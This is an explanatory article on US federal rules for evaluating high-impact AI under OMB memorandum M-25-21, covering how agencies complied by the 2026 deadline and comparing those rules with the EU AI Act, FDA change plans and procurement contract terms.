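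## Who must evaluate, who reviews the result, and what US agencies have done

Whether a US federal agency must evaluate an AI system before scaling it depends on the software's role in a decision, as with New York's hiring audits. The duties come from OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, which defined high-impact AI.

The memorandum binds federal executive agencies, with exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. It does not bind states, cities or private companies. It creates no rights for the public, so someone whose payment stops cannot rely on it in court.

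### What the memorandum requires

OMB presumes AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision in any of 15 areas. These include diagnosing patients, deciding on benefits, detecting fraud against government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a system in one of these areas is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

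Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". It must also write an impact assessment, which includes:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data, and whether they suit that purpose
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and plans to reduce them
- costs and expected savings
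- a schedule for reassessment, including after any significant modification
- the comments of an independent reviewer from within the agency who took no part in developing the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

After launch, the agency must keep monitoring the system, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by the system's decisions must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

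To compare the AI system with the existing process, an agency must know how well that process performs. The signature makes the signer accountable for the decision to scale. But OMB lets each agency decide what level of performance is appropriate instead of setting a minimum.

The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum told agencies to demonstrate through testing that a system would achieve its expected benefits, "or else the agency should not use the AI" (quoted in Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). M-25-21, which replaced it, still requires agencies to stop using a system if they cannot properly reduce the risks, but they now only have to identify the expected benefits. An agency could therefore complete all the required documents for a tool that performs no better than its caseworkers. M-25-21 also dropped the requirements to notify people harmed by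 an AI-enabled decision and to let people opt out of such decisions.

### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from these practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the system can opt in and out, when possible, and get enough notice to make an informed choice.
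- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The full duties therefore begin when the agency moves from pilot to production. This is sensible because an agency cannot report how a system performs in real work until it has tried it there. But OMB gives no figure for "limited". The invented benefits agency's pilot, with 3,400 applications over three months, would probably qualify, but a trial that includes every caseworker and has no end date should not. A chief AI officer, whose job also includes promoting AI, decides the cases in between.

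GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 AI uses across 56 federal agencies, about twice the 2024 figure. Most were in pilots or had not yet been deployed, according to the news site FedScoop.

A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Reclassifying a system as not high-impact is less demanding, because it removes all the requirements at once and needs no yearly certification.

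### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document their compliance or stop using the systems that fell short. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers and published inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
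| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its independent review and monitoring plans unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
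| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every non-compliant use; listed one high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no update |

The best evidence that the deadline had some effect is that Veterans Affairs took four systems out of use. The department's 90 completed entries are weaker evidence because they record only that it carried out each step, not whether the tools improved veterans' care.

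FedScoop found hardly any waivers. In the one it describes, the Energy Department excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

### What has happened since

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July, more than three months late. In January it had listed 51 high-impact uses and 46 that it "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Officers had been using it since May 2025, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished an impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

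The July inventory filled in most of the missing entries for high-impact uses. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* also describes several changes that reduced the department's duties or left less information on record:

- Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and erased the entries on its safeguards.
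- ICE relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries too. Those had all read "in-progress".
- The department retired three high-impact systems. One scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond, and ICE had used it since 2019. Another, which screened job applicants' résumés, had been in use only since January.

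By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration upgraded one system, a screening tool, to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but listed an appeal process as not applicable.

In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. In *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM explains that agencies had been "overly cautious" and that hiring takes 87 days on average. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* that the advice covers AI that assesses applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it.

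In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's AI inventory omitted a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes fraud detection in government services. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to identify high-impact uses better.

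### Is reclassification the rule working?

Some reclassifications are plausible. Copilot is mainly an office assistant, and a tool that drafts emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's benefits. If an agency labels too many systems high-impact, its few reviewers will have less time for the ones that can hurt people. It is also a good result when an agency retires a system that is not worth the cost of the safeguards.

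The decision about the DHS identity tool is harder to defend. The inventory doesn't indicate that the tool's function changed, and outsiders cannot assess an unexplained decision. Moving an operational system back to pilot status is worse, because it can exempt a system already in regular use from the full duties. If ICE did reduce the tool to a small trial, it could have published the trial's size and end date.

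The variation between agencies also suggests that they apply different standards. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands* reports that Health and Human Services classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs and 36% at Justice. The departments do different work, which explains part of the gap. But Health and Human Services left out a system that would give scholarship essays their first scores, which could easily decide who gets a scholarship.

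Before the deadline, Friedler and Selbst argued that OMB defers to the agencies because it has one small technical office for thousands of systems and the agencies know their own work. The result depends heavily on each agency's effort. In the 2024 inventories, Veterans Affairs had extended its deadline for most systems but assessed the rest in detail, and admitted that one suicide-risk model's performance was getting worse. The Justice Department took no extensions and entered "None" under key risks for every deployed system it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

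Friedler and Selbst conclude that the rule's effect depends on whether each administration enforces it and on outside pressure. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she has some stake in its reputation, but the events of 2026 fit their analysis, since the rule worked where agencies wanted it to. FedScoop's reports mention no case of OMB ordering an agency to switch off a system.

Agencies could settle many of these disputes by measuring how much a system influences decisions. For example, the benefits agency could hide the flag from caseworkers on a random half of the applications the tool flags. If caseworkers' errors are unrelated to the tool's, those who do not see the flags should send about 24% of these applications to investigators (half of the 640 faulty ones and 6.5% of the 920 correct ones). If caseworkers who see the flags send 90%, the tool has changed the decision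 in at least 66% of cases. That would be strong evidence that the tool is a principal basis for investigating people. If caseworkers sent 90% with the flags and 87% without them, the agency would have a good case for reclassifying the tool.

Such a test would also check OPM's assumption that officials review the evidence independently. Reviewing 1,560 flags a month at half an hour each would occupy about five full-time caseworkers. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the Agriculture Department doubts that agencies can keep people reviewing AI output with their present staff. An agency that calls a tool low-risk because staff check its output should have to show that they have time to do so.

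### How the EU's AI Act differs

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to companies as well as public bodies, and national authorities can investigate and impose penalties. Its "high-risk" category includes many of the same uses as OMB's high-impact category, such as recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

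The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. This comes closer to requiring triggers than the US memorandum does. But the provider chooses the thresholds and, for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, also assesses its own compliance, so a hospital or benefits office still needs its own thresholds.

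A provider can test many kinds of high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, but the rules are stricter than those for a US federal pilot. The provider generally needs approval from a national authority and informed consent from the people involved. The test can last six months and can be extended once for up to six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. To meet that last condition, a benefits agency would have to work out how to restore a wrongly stopped payment before the test began.

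An organisation that pilots a product already on the market gets no such regime. Once the duties are in force, they apply from the first live case. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

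The Act also exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. A tool that scores benefit applicants would probably count as profiling, even if a caseworker reviews every score. The profiling rule closes part of the gap left by the phrase "principal basis" in the United States.

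The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers have already changed the dates once, so an organisation should check the current text of the Act before planning around them. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

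### Approving updates before they happen

Requiring a full new review after every update would discourage useful improvements, but ignoring updates would let an untested version replace a tested one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to avoid both problems.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, sets the method and pass marks for testing each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the manufacturer should not release a version that fails its tests.

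The benefits agency could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan might let the vendor retrain the tool on newer applications or adjust the flagging score, but not extend the tool to another benefit. The agency would test each new version on its 2,000 rechecked applications, of which about 160 contain errors. It would accept a new version only if that version found at most eight fewer errors than the original (a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity) and wrongly flagged at most 18 more of the 1,840 correct applications (a loss of one point in specificity). If a version failed, the agency would keep using the old one.

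The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under a related provision for systems that keep learning after launch, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start do not count as substantial. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan reassessments after significant modifications, but it has no equivalent to advance approval.

These plans cover only changes that someone announces and controls, so the agency still needs a fixed version of any language model it rents and has to monitor for drift.

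### What makes a reviewer independent

M-25-21 requires a reviewer who was not involved in developing the system, but that person still works for the agency and may report to the manager who wants the system. The official who signs to accept the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but is free to ignore them. If the official signs despite a critical review, there is at least a record that an auditor can find later.

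Small agencies may have trouble finding a reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, found that all five agencies it examined had difficulty getting access to technical experts. If an agency has only two data scientists, both have probably worked on the project. It could exchange reviewers with another agency, though an outsider will need time to learn how the work is done.

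Canada's federal government requires more senior approval for riskier AI systems. Departments answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, as Friedler and Selbst explain. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems at the two lowest risk levels, while those at the highest level require approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. This makes it harder for a project's sponsor to approve their own riskiest system, but it also gives departments a reason to choose answers that lower the score.

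An evaluator paid by the vendor may want the vendor's next contract, and one paid by the project team may want to please the team. The organisation can reduce this pressure by paying from a separate budget, fixing the fee before any results exist and having the report sent directly to whoever decides whether to scale. The evaluator should also get the case-level data, since a vendor's summary can leave out awkward cases, and have the right to publish unfavourable findings.

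Independent bodies can catch what an internal process misses. For example, an inspector general challenged the Small Business Administration's classification of its fraud pilot. But inspectors general usually review only a few systems, and they do so late, so they cannot replace a reviewer who sees the evidence before an agency expands a tool's use.

### Testing a system that belongs to someone else

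Agencies usually buy AI and often cannot inspect the model or its training data. OMB still requires the tests. An agency without access can query the service and observe its output, or send evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back.

Querying the service is usually better than sending cases to the vendor. The agency can keep the correct answers to itself, repeat the test whenever it likes and check which version responded, if the service reports one. If the agency sends its cases to the vendor, the vendor's staff can look at them, correct the output by hand or use them to tune the next version. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which GAO summarises, is stricter and directs agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations inaccessible to the vendor and make that data as similar as possible to the data in real use.

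The two memoranda are hard to reconcile if the vendor has to run the test. The benefits agency could send the applications without the correct answers, set a short deadline for the results, and afterwards treat those applications as known to the vendor. It should keep a second set of applications for testing later versions. Better still, the agency could run the vendor's software on a computer it controls, with no connection back to the vendor, although this may be impossible for a large language model that only the vendor can host.

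Tests from the outside can measure how often a tool is wrong and for whom. They are less useful for finding out why, so the agency may also need the vendor's documents on training data and known weaknesses. The agency has the most leverage to demand these documents before it signs the contract.

### What belongs in the contract

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Several had problems that began with the contract:

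| What went wrong | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|
| The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not require a vendor to test its disaster-planning tool after the award | A right to testing before the award, during use and after each update |
| FEMA lacked the rights to share another tool's damage assessments with state and federal partners | Rights to use, keep and share the outputs and logs |
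| The Pentagon's Maven programme, which analyses images to find possible targets, could not hold early vendors to account because it had not defined its requirements | Performance requirements with numbers, measured on the agency's own cases |
| A maintenance-software vendor added a chatbot that the General Services Administration had not asked for | Notice of new AI features, and a right to refuse them |

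OMB also advises agencies to prevent vendors from using government data to train commercial products without express permission, and to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in. For a high-impact system, the agency needs the right to suspend use immediately when a trigger requires it, without first proving that the vendor broke the contract. It should also be able to retrieve its records in a usable form if it leaves the vendor.

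The right to stop does an agency little good if it has already paid for three years. A contract can instead cover only the pilot and give the agency an option to extend at a set price. Maven later used a version of this approach, awarding small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger contracts. Vendors may charge more for this flexibility, and a small agency has less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

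The need to buy quickly can conflict with securing the right to require testing. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product may be out of date. FEMA used an existing contract for its planning tool because it could not otherwise meet its deadlines, and so lost the right to require testing. An agency can save time by reusing clauses that worked elsewhere, but GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, though all four agreed to start.

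Veterans Affairs stopped one of the 13 projects before production, which is sometimes the right result of an evaluation. It had tried a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. But officials did not document what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

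GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. The contracts it analysed predate OMB's 2025 memoranda, so they cannot show whether the new guidance has helped. They do show that an agency can lose the ability to evaluate a system as soon as it signs the contract, long before there are pilot results to review.
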